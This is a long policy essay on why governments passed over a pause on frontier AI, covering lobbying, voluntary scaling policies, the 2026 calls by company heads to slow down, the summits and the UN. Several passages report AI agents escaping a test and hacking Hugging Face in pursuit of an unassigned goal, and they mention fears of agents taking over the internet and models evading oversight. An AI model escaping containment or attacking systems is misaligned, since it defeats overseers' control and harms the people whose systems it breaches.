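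The last channel is the movement of people between companies and government. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI, helped prepare the Bletchley summit and written the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He had since taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict before agreeing to it, and what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious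 to manage by having him step out of particular decisions.

Clifford took the job years after the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have shaped what he told ministers in 2023. Officials who hope to work for AI companies later may go easier on them, but Onwurah's letter contains no evidence that Clifford did. David Sacks moved in the other direction, from investing in Silicon Valley to shaping much of the Trump administration's AI policy. If he brought an investor's view of regulation with him, nobody needed to lobby him to adopt it.

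### Voluntary codes as a way to head off regulation

If companies wrote their scaling policies to discourage governments from going further, then lobbying and scaling policies are a single explanation rather than competing ones. Researchers had studied this tactic in other industries before any AI company had a scaling policy. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) explains that a firm may do more than the law requires to convince citizens, activists and politicians that it is already solving the problem, so that they see no need for stricter rules.

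*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) mathematically models how a firm might regulate itself to head off public rules. The model includes activists who can boycott the firm and, in some versions, a public regulator. Without a regulator, being able to self-regulate hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott until it does. With a regulator, being able to self-regulate helps the firm, which does just enough to make public rules less likely. Activists then boycott to make those rules more likely. On this account, campaigners for a pause had reason to be wary of scaling policies even if each policy made AI somewhat safer.

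The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this changed their demand for government regulation. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

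The leading AI developers came close to meeting that condition in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's policy was the only one in September, but by late October seven companies, including most of the best-known Western developers, had replied to the British government about theirs. A minister reading those replies could believe that the whole frontier industry was taking part. The experiments suggest that Anthropic's policy would have done little to reduce the demand for regulation if it had remained the only one.

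The comparison is limited because companies can obey most environmental rules and keep operating, whereas a pause stops the activity itself. A pause also had far less public support to begin with. And the experiment measured stated opinions, not cabinet decisions. Other American experiments have found that, depending on people's politics, a company's announcement can increase their support for a law, perhaps because it persuades them that the problem is real. A published policy that describes how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could plausibly have the same effect.

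Lobbying and voluntary codes worked together in one European episode. In November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had campaigned for lighter rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, France's former digital minister. The EU adopted binding duties for these developers anyway. Lobbying of this kind could win over three large governments without deciding the result, although the dispute was over regulation, not a pause.

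The people who first promoted scaling policies seem less likely to have intended them to prevent regulation than the companies that published safety policies and then opposed SB 1047. In 2023 both METR and Amodei warned against treating the policies as a substitute for stronger measures. Intention matters because it determines whether lobbying and framing were separate causes. If companies adopted their policies to ward off a pause, lobbying was the underlying cause and the language of responsible scaling was the means. If researchers who feared AI wrote the policies in good faith, and officials then found them convenient, the framing had an effect of its own. Companies' internal messages could show which happened, but the published policies would read the same either way.

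Some legislators have begun to doubt that voluntary promises are enough. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the letter where she raised Clifford's appointment, Onwurah also asked whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough or was planning legal requirements.

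### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies began asking governments to help them slow down. Amodei said he had changed his mind since 2023 because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

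He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons up to a full pause.

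Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the second needed government help because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the US government for an exemption, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI, who had signed the 2023 open letter, also agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 and that the company had discussed pausing some tests.

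Staff at the laboratories had organised before their chief executives did. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the means to control the speed of AI development so that it could be slowed later. In the week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved the problem of making AI do what people intend well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

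None of these people was asking for an immediate pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, Amodei (2026) was firmer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. Speed limits come closer to a conditional pause than anything in the White House accord described below, but they would still allow development to continue. In September, therefore, the government was responding to a request much milder than a pause.

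#### What the companies stood to gain

Critics suspected the companies of seeking capture of the second kind. The American Conservative argued that the rules would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. It also questioned how independent Anthropic's evaluators would be, since the company had hired the consultancy Accenture to do the work for $1 billion over five years. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, a group that opposes much business regulation, wrote in Townhall that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect the two leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should regulate itself.

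The companies have interests both for and against a slowdown. If every laboratory slowed down equally, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay in front, which supports the critics. But investors value both companies for models they have not yet built, and a slowdown would delay those models. In February, seven months before it asked for rules that would bind everyone, Anthropic had also loosened its own promise to pause. A sceptic can take this as proof that the company never meant to accept the losses from stopping. It is equally consistent with Amodei's argument that a company acting alone gives up its position for little gain in safety and needs its rivals to slow down too.

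### How Washington answered

President Trump refused the next day. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he conceded that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not materialise. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the only control AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as WYSO reports. The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. During the five-minute call, which was broadcast live, Trump said the fears were "a hoax". Huang has also dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

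Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued some 50 years earlier that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Sacks made Stigler's argument against Amodei's proposal, which he said smacked of "regulatory capture". Trump and Sacks thus rejected the same proposal for incompatible reasons, since rules that bankrupted the leading companies could not also entrench them.

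Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission". A company acting alone doesn't need permission, but rivals who agree on a speed limit, as in Amodei's second step, might well need it under antitrust law. Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, since they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If so, the companies had a selfish reason to want slower progress, but only because they believed the danger was real.

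According to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026), Speaker Johnson said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". Amodei had not asked for one. Johnson did not object to companies slowing themselves down and wanted them to sit down with Congress to find a balance. According to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he thought it was the industry's job to make its technology safe and warned against regulation that would "smother American innovation". This added the growth explanation to his worry about China. His trust in the companies resembles the scaling-policy explanation, except that he mentioned no thresholds at which they would have to stop.

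Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express relates this to a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. A larger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations in which both countries would rationally keep an agreement. Anyone who believes the winner takes everything, as Bessent and Trump seemed to, is assuming the largest possible advantage and will see little point in negotiating limits.

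### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

The companies promised four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for risks such as dangerous skills in biology or hacking, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord prescribes no single testing method. The Western Journal's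 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

Amodei got part of what he had asked for. The first step he asked for was outside evaluation, and in November he welcomed the accord for advocating something similar across the industry. But the companies got no agreed limit on the rate of progress, and none of the accord's four layers commits them to stop training or hold back a model at a stated threshold. On that point the accord is weaker than both Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy and the British guide of the same year, which asked companies to prepare for a pause.

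The accord also reverses the order of events usually described in research on pre-emption, in which companies offer a voluntary code to avoid a law that the government might pass. Two of the signatories had asked for government rules, and an administration that did not want to write any offered them a voluntary code instead. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had opposed action by Congress two weeks earlier, predicted that the meeting would be remembered as one of the most historic ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). A refusal followed by a code would be expected if governments cite voluntary safety policies after ruling out stronger measures for other reasons. Ministers in 2023 may have proceeded in the opposite order.

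### The June suspension of two Anthropic models

Three months before it refused to slow AI down, the same administration had forced a leading company to withdraw its best models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the two models off for all customers to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available. Garekar describes this as a ban on the models that lasted a couple of weeks, though the order itself was narrower.

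Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. It said the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures for doing so.

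National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order behind the suspension the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. An Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes it as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. The order was not a pause, because it did not limit training and Anthropic could have kept building a stronger model throughout the suspension.

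The episode still bears on the lobbying explanation. Within hours, officials imposed a costly restriction on a company that publicly opposed it, using a law written for another purpose. An administration that simply obeyed the AI industry would not have done this. That same month, Trump signed an order letting companies decide whether the government should review their new models. He seemed willing to act against a specific national security threat while leaving general safety questions to the companies. Rivalry with other countries explains this better than industry pressure does. But the restriction applied to only one company, and its rivals had no reason to lobby against it.

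### Which companies prevailed

On the simplest reading, the events of September show that the leading laboratories do not dictate American policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a fearful industry facing fearless governments. The companies that asked for a slowdown build most of the American frontier models, and they had money, expertise and the president's attention, but Trump turned them down within two days. If deference to these companies had kept a pause off the agenda, their change of mind should have moved the administration at least some way towards limits on the speed of AI development, and it did not.

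The other reading is that part of the industry asked for a slowdown and a larger part preferred to carry on. A slower race would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Townhall puts spending on data centres in 2026 at $700 billion, and builders, power companies and investors depend on that spending continuing. Ossowski celebrated the accord because it kept the whole industry running at full speed, including Nvidia, Meta and the suppliers of energy and infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also publicly welcomed the accord. An administration that listened mainly to these companies would have acted much as this one did.

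Trump's telephone call to Huang is weaker evidence for the second reading than it seems, because Trump had refused a slowdown the day before and had revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in January 2025. Huang may have influenced him earlier and in private, but the public record shows that the two men already agreed. Sacks's hostility is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from his background as an investor or from a sincere belief that China is close behind. The second reading would have stronger support if an official had leaned towards a slowdown and then changed course after hearing from the companies that opposed one.

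Lobbyists also tend to find it easier to stop a government from acting than to make it act, particularly in the United States, where a bill can fail in either chamber of Congress or be vetoed by the president. Anthropic and OpenAI could not obtain limits on the pace of AI in September, but that is weak evidence about whether AI companies could have blocked such limits if a president had wanted them. The lobbying explanation could therefore still be correct, since it assumes only that companies can block limits. Their defeat does contradict the broader claim that Washington does whatever the leading laboratories want.

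The refusal in September 2026 also came from an administration that had taken office promising American dominance in AI. The governments that first ignored the open letter, in the spring and summer of 2023, had different leaders and heard different advice. An official who trusted the leading laboratories would have had little reason to consider a pause in 2023, since even Amodei thought it premature, but would have supported a slowdown by September 2026. Trump's refusal shows that his administration did not trust the laboratories in this way, but not whether British or American officials did three years earlier.

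## The 2025 Paris summit's turn away from safety

Trump refused a slowdown that company heads had publicly asked for. The Paris explanation is about an earlier step, whether governments had a forum where one of them could propose a pause to the others. From 2023 the obvious forum was a series of international AI summits. At the third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the hosts dropped most of the talk of catastrophe. This explains why no government took up a pause only if the summits had been moving towards one, Paris stopped them, and governments had nowhere else to propose it.

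### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit and limited it to 100 people from about 30 countries. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to safety as priorities. France named its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and admitted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS took "action" to mean AI adoption.

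A month before the summit, Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues at GovAI wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that they expected safety to remain a core component of the track on trust in AI. The other four tracks were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

Little of this remained at the event itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who supported Bletchley's aims, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had started at Bletchley, took place in a back room.

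The closing statement had 61 signatories, including China. It still called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", among other things, according to *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). But the concrete actions that CSIS lists are a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs.

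### What became of Seoul's risk thresholds

The biggest setback for people hoping for a coordinated pause was the fate of a plan made at the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union had agreed to identify thresholds at which building or using a frontier model would pose severe risks without mitigation. They aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Their examples of severe risk were a model that gave meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

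Shared thresholds could have triggered a coordinated conditional pause, but the ministers never settled what governments would do when a model crossed one. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, left that decision to the companies. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would settle where risks become severe. A company that holds back a finished model can still train the next one. China joined the discussions but did not sign, so one of the two countries most needed for a coordinated pause had not accepted even the plan.

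*AI risk thresholds*, advice to the Paris organisers from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommended that every participating country formally promise to help develop such thresholds. None of the actions CSIS lists concerns such thresholds.

Companies did more than governments to meet the Paris deadline. Sixteen, including one Chinese developer, Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the summit, and many did. By February 2025 the companies therefore had their own thresholds, while governments had not agreed on any shared ones. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complain in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the hosts left any follow-up off the programme, and CSIS noted that the companies used the summit to show off new products.

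### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told leaders at the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in *Remarks* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and other countries' partner of choice, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and should create jobs for American workers. He added that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

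Vance came closest to addressing a pause when he said that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written by a supporter on the day of the speech, described interest groups at the earlier summits as trying to "slow or even pause" AI. It concluded that Washington wanted no part of those efforts. Vance had not said this himself, but his argument against restricting development applies to a pause as well as to milder rules.

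Vance's reasons were economic growth, America's lead in AI and suspicion of the largest companies. None of them depended on anything that happened in Paris, and Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI oversight three weeks earlier. The speech announced American policy to an international audience used to a different message.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement, for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Baroness Twycross, following up a House of Lords question in writing on 24 July 2025, explained that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security (Twycross, 2025).

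The prime minister's spokesman had told reporters almost word for word the same thing in February. Ministers gave the same reason for five months, but that doesn't show it was why they made the decision. The spokesman had also insisted that the decision was "not about the U.S.", but a government hoping for good relations with a new American administration had a motive not to leave it isolated.

Britain's later conduct fits the stated reason. Days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it later increased the institute's funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, describing loss of control over advanced AI as catastrophic and something to avoid "at all costs". This is a problem for the Paris explanation, because Britain remained interested in the worst risks after the summit and still did not propose a pause. Twycross instead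 described future legislation that would encourage innovation and "minimise burden on businesses".

### Competing accounts of the turn

French industrial policy explains most of the change in the agenda. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Campos and Touzet call it a successful fundraiser. He also promised to "simplify" regulation and to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as Duball reported in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. France had already pressed for lighter rules in November 2023, during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The dates also fit this explanation, since ministers in Seoul were already using the name "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, more than five months before Trump's re-election.

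The new American administration took office too late to choose the summit's name, and probably its tracks, but it may have influenced the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the demand failed on at least the environment. The United States then refused to sign. Vance's speech came after the drafting, since all EU governments had approved endorsing the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before he spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

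Some observers attribute the turn to fatigue with talk of extinction. Banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), thought that policymakers had fundamentally changed their outlook since Bletchley, and that hopes of economic gain had replaced fears of AI destroying humanity. The slogans are good evidence of what the hosts wanted people to think, but weak evidence that other governments had tired of the subject. The host was also courting investors, which gave him a reason to call the fears exaggerated.

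A more favourable account is that France was correcting Bletchley's narrow focus by making room for harms that AI already causes and for countries that Britain had not invited. An essay republished by eTrade for all praises the summit for this rebalancing. The summit's statement fits this account, since it addressed jobs, the environment and unequal access to AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of present harms at the event was "notably muted" too. If France had mainly wanted to correct the balance, it would presumably have given those harms the time it took from extinction.

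Several of these motives could have operated together. French interests best explain why the agenda changed in 2024, while American politics better explains why a demanding agreement was so unlikely by 2025.

### Cause or symptom

The Paris summit took place almost two years after the open letter of March 2023, so it cannot explain why governments passed over a pause in 2023 and 2024. The earlier summits were not clearly heading towards one either. At Bletchley a pause came up in one session as a possibility, and in Seoul the ministers planned thresholds. Governments were most willing to discuss catastrophe in those months, but none of them adopted a pause as policy.

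The explanation is harder to dismiss if it covers only the period from 2025. If France had followed the Seoul plan, governments might have agreed in Paris on what counts as a severe risk. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they could have asked whether a model had crossed a threshold they had all accepted. Dennis and colleagues also thought the summit series would be hard to replace. It was the only AI forum that had included both the United States and China from the start. Both countries also sit in the United Nations (UN), but Dennis and colleagues judged the UN ill suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers.

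But France, as host, could only put the thresholds on the agenda. Even if it had given them a full day, the Trump administration would still have opposed restrictions for its own reasons, and China had already declined to sign in Seoul. The most likely result would have been a set of thresholds that Europe, Britain and some others accepted. Those might have been useful to a later American president, but they would not have amounted to a pause or bound most of the companies that build frontier models.

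The causes of the turn also weaken the case for treating it as a separate explanation. If Macron remade the summit to attract investment, the growth explanation accounts for both the summit and the missing pause. The same applies to Vance, whose speech expressed an American policy already in force. The summit is a separate explanation only if it changed what some government did afterwards.

The Paris summit offers a small test of the scaling-policy explanation. Governments let their joint work on thresholds drop there, and with it the alternative that had supposedly made a pause look unnecessary, but they still did not take up a pause. Other obstacles were so strong by then that this proves little about 2023, though it suggests that removing the alternative was not enough to revive the idea of a pause.

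### New Delhi and the United Nations

In 2026, governments had several opportunities to raise a pause at other meetings where AI's dangers were on the agenda. If they had lacked only a place to discuss it, at least one of them should have done so.

India held the next summit in February 2026. The signatories of its New Delhi Declaration, reproduced in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and took note of several voluntary and non-binding initiatives. They set no thresholds and did not mention a pause. According to TIME, the summit was as much a trade fair as a venue for diplomacy, as Paris had been, and China was almost absent, although it endorsed the declaration.

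The American delegation treated the New Delhi summit as a continuation of Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the delegation, recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). Unlike in Paris, however, the United States signed the summit's declaration.

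| Summit and text | Signatories | United States | China | Britain | Plans for dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Each country to build its own risk-based policies |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 28 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Proposals for shared risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | No concrete action |
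| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Voluntary measures led by industry |

The United States and China have signed the same summit text only twice, and both texts left every government free to decide its own policy. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Few AI agreements would be further from voluntary cooperation than a coordinated pause.

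Governments could also discuss AI at the UN, and had done so before the summits that followed Bletchley. The Security Council, where the United States and China both have permanent seats, first discussed the risks of AI in 2023 and did so again in 2024, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. Contributors sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports how they ranked their priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the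 skills and infrastructure to develop and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This is unusually direct evidence that many governments wanted more access to AI while people outside government were asking them for more caution. A scientific panel reported to the same meeting that reliable methods of control were lagging behind AI agents' capabilities, but its chairs declined to recommend policies so that nobody could accuse the panel of politics.

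The best opportunity came on 23 September 2026, when the Security Council heard from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who had both called for slower development less than two weeks earlier. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Reuters) and that the race was "the product of choices" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*), and he urged governments to establish binding international frameworks. Amodei suggested agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) records no proposal for a pause from any of the company heads.

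The two governments that matter most then took opposite positions. The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. China's position left more room for joint limits, but calling for global governance is much weaker than supporting a halt.

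The Paris summit may have changed officials' attitudes as well as the venue, and they may have carried those attitudes to New Delhi, Geneva and New York. But the American officials who spoke there were repeating a policy older than the summit. Blaming Paris for the lack of a pause would require evidence that an official had meant to raise one before February 2025 and gave up the idea because of what happened at the summit. Governments could also start a coordinated pause without a summit. The United States and China opened their own dialogue on AI in September 2026, and neither government publicly proposed a pause there.

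## How process tracing can tell these causes apart

Each of the six explanations fits some of what governments have said and done, so a document that fits one of them may prove very little. A speech in which a minister praises growth, warns about China and welcomes company safety policies fits three explanations. Statistical comparison is poorly suited to separating these causes because it relies on many cases, and only a few governments could have made a pause work, none of which adopted one.

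Political scientists use process tracing to test explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) explains the method through a Sherlock Holmes story, treating the suspects as rival explanations and the clues as evidence. A clue helps only if it is more likely under some explanations than under others, and judging that takes background knowledge. For example, someone who doesn't know how ministries write papers cannot tell whether a deleted paragraph is routine editing or a change of policy.

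Collier puts description before explanation, because explaining a change requires an accurate picture of the situation before and after it. He suggests starting with a timeline. One of his examples, a 1999 study by Nina Tannenwald, also concerns something a government did not do. She argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 created a taboo that later kept the United States from using them again. To test this, she first had to establish that people were horrified, how widespread the reaction was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Anyone testing the scaling-policy explanation would similarly need to establish first which officials knew of the policies, how seriously those officials took them, and whether they saw them as an answer to calls for a pause.

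### Four tests of an explanation

Collier sets out four tests, adapted from categories that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed in 1997. The tests differ in whether failing one rules out an explanation and whether passing one confirms it. The documents in the examples below are imaginary.

A **straw in the wind** is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible without confirming it or ruling it out. Suppose an official wrote in their diary in October 2023 that Anthropic's new scaling policy was "sensible". This would slightly support the scaling-policy explanation, but the official could have admired the policy and still opposed a pause because of China. Several such clues can together make a good case if they support the same explanation.

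A **hoop test** is one that an explanation must pass to stay under consideration. Scaling policies could have led a ministry to drop a pause only if somebody there knew about them at the time. If the ministry's complete file shows that nobody had heard of them until a month after the decision, the explanation fails for that decision. If the officials did know, the explanation remains possible, but passing the test doesn't rule out its rivals.

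A **smoking gun** is enough to confirm an explanation, though an explanation can be true without one. Suppose an official struck out a draft policy paper's recommendation for a moratorium and wrote in the margin, "Not needed now that the companies have thresholds." That note would be hard to explain unless scaling policies had affected the decision. Not finding such a note would barely weaken the explanation, because officials rarely write down their reasons so plainly. Finding one would not show that scaling policies were the only cause, since a smoking gun does not exclude other explanations, as Andrew Bennett points out in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014).

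A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Full minutes of a private cabinet discussion might do this. Suppose they show that ministers accepted the economic cost of a coordinated pause, noted that China had offered to stop too, and dismissed company policies as inadequate, but abandoned the plan solely because their intelligence agencies could not detect cheating. Those minutes would confirm the verification explanation and almost rule out the others.

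Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare, and Collier says that researchers usually have to combine weaker ones. Holmes clears two human suspects with hoop tests and then concludes, mostly from straws in the wind, that a racehorse killed its trainer. Elimination works only if the true explanation is on the list, and the six explanations for the absence of a pause may leave one out. Ministers may have thought the risk from AI too small to justify stopping. A researcher who eliminated five of the six would still have to test that possibility before treating the sixth as proved.

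The same clue can also count as a different test depending on what the investigator assumes. The trainer in the story carried a surgical knife. If carrying one is extremely unusual, the knife is a smoking gun showing that he meant to injure the horse, but if it is only a little odd, the knife is a straw in the wind. Mahoney, another political scientist, notes that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them. The imaginary note about company thresholds would be much weaker evidence if its author were known for finding polite reasons to refuse things.

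Collier also describes a test, taken from Mahoney, that looks for side effects of a cause. These are results that may not have helped bring about the outcome but still suggest that the cause was at work. If governments have not taken up a pause because they could not verify it, one such side effect would be government-funded research into ways of checking a pause. These clues are generally "straws in the wind", meaning they make an explanation more or less plausible but neither confirm it nor rule it out.

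### What each explanation predicts

Beach and Pedersen, in *Process Tracing Methods*, give separate guidance for working out a theory, developing tests from it and handling the evidence. Keeping these stages apart helps when the evidence is government papers, because an investigator who reads the papers first can easily find a passage to suit any theory. The table therefore sets out what one would expect to find under each explanation inside a government that had at least discussed a pause.

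| Explanation | When the pause drops out | Who drops it | Reason given in private | What would change the government's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | After officials learn of company policies, from about September 2023 | Officials who write AI safety policy | Company thresholds already deal with the danger | Companies weakening or ignoring their thresholds |
| China | When security staff review the proposal | Defence, intelligence and foreign policy officials | China would catch up or overtake | A credible Chinese offer to stop as well |
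| Verification | After specialists assess a coordinated pause | Arms control and intelligence specialists | Nobody could detect cheating in time | A successful trial of inspections |
| Growth | When economic officials estimate the cost, or before anyone starts a draft | Finance and business ministries | The country would lose investment and jobs | Evidence that a pause would cost little, or the end of the investment boom |
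| Lobbying | Soon after contact with companies or investors | Ministers and advisers close to the industry | Companies object, or might move abroad | The same companies asking for a pause |
| Paris | During or after preparations for the summit of February 2025 | Diplomats and summit organisers | Other governments no longer want to discuss it | A new forum that includes the United States and China |

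Timing is the easiest of these predictions to check, because most documents are dated. It can rule out a cause that arose after the decision, but it cannot distinguish concern about China from concern about growth, since both predate the 2023 open letter.

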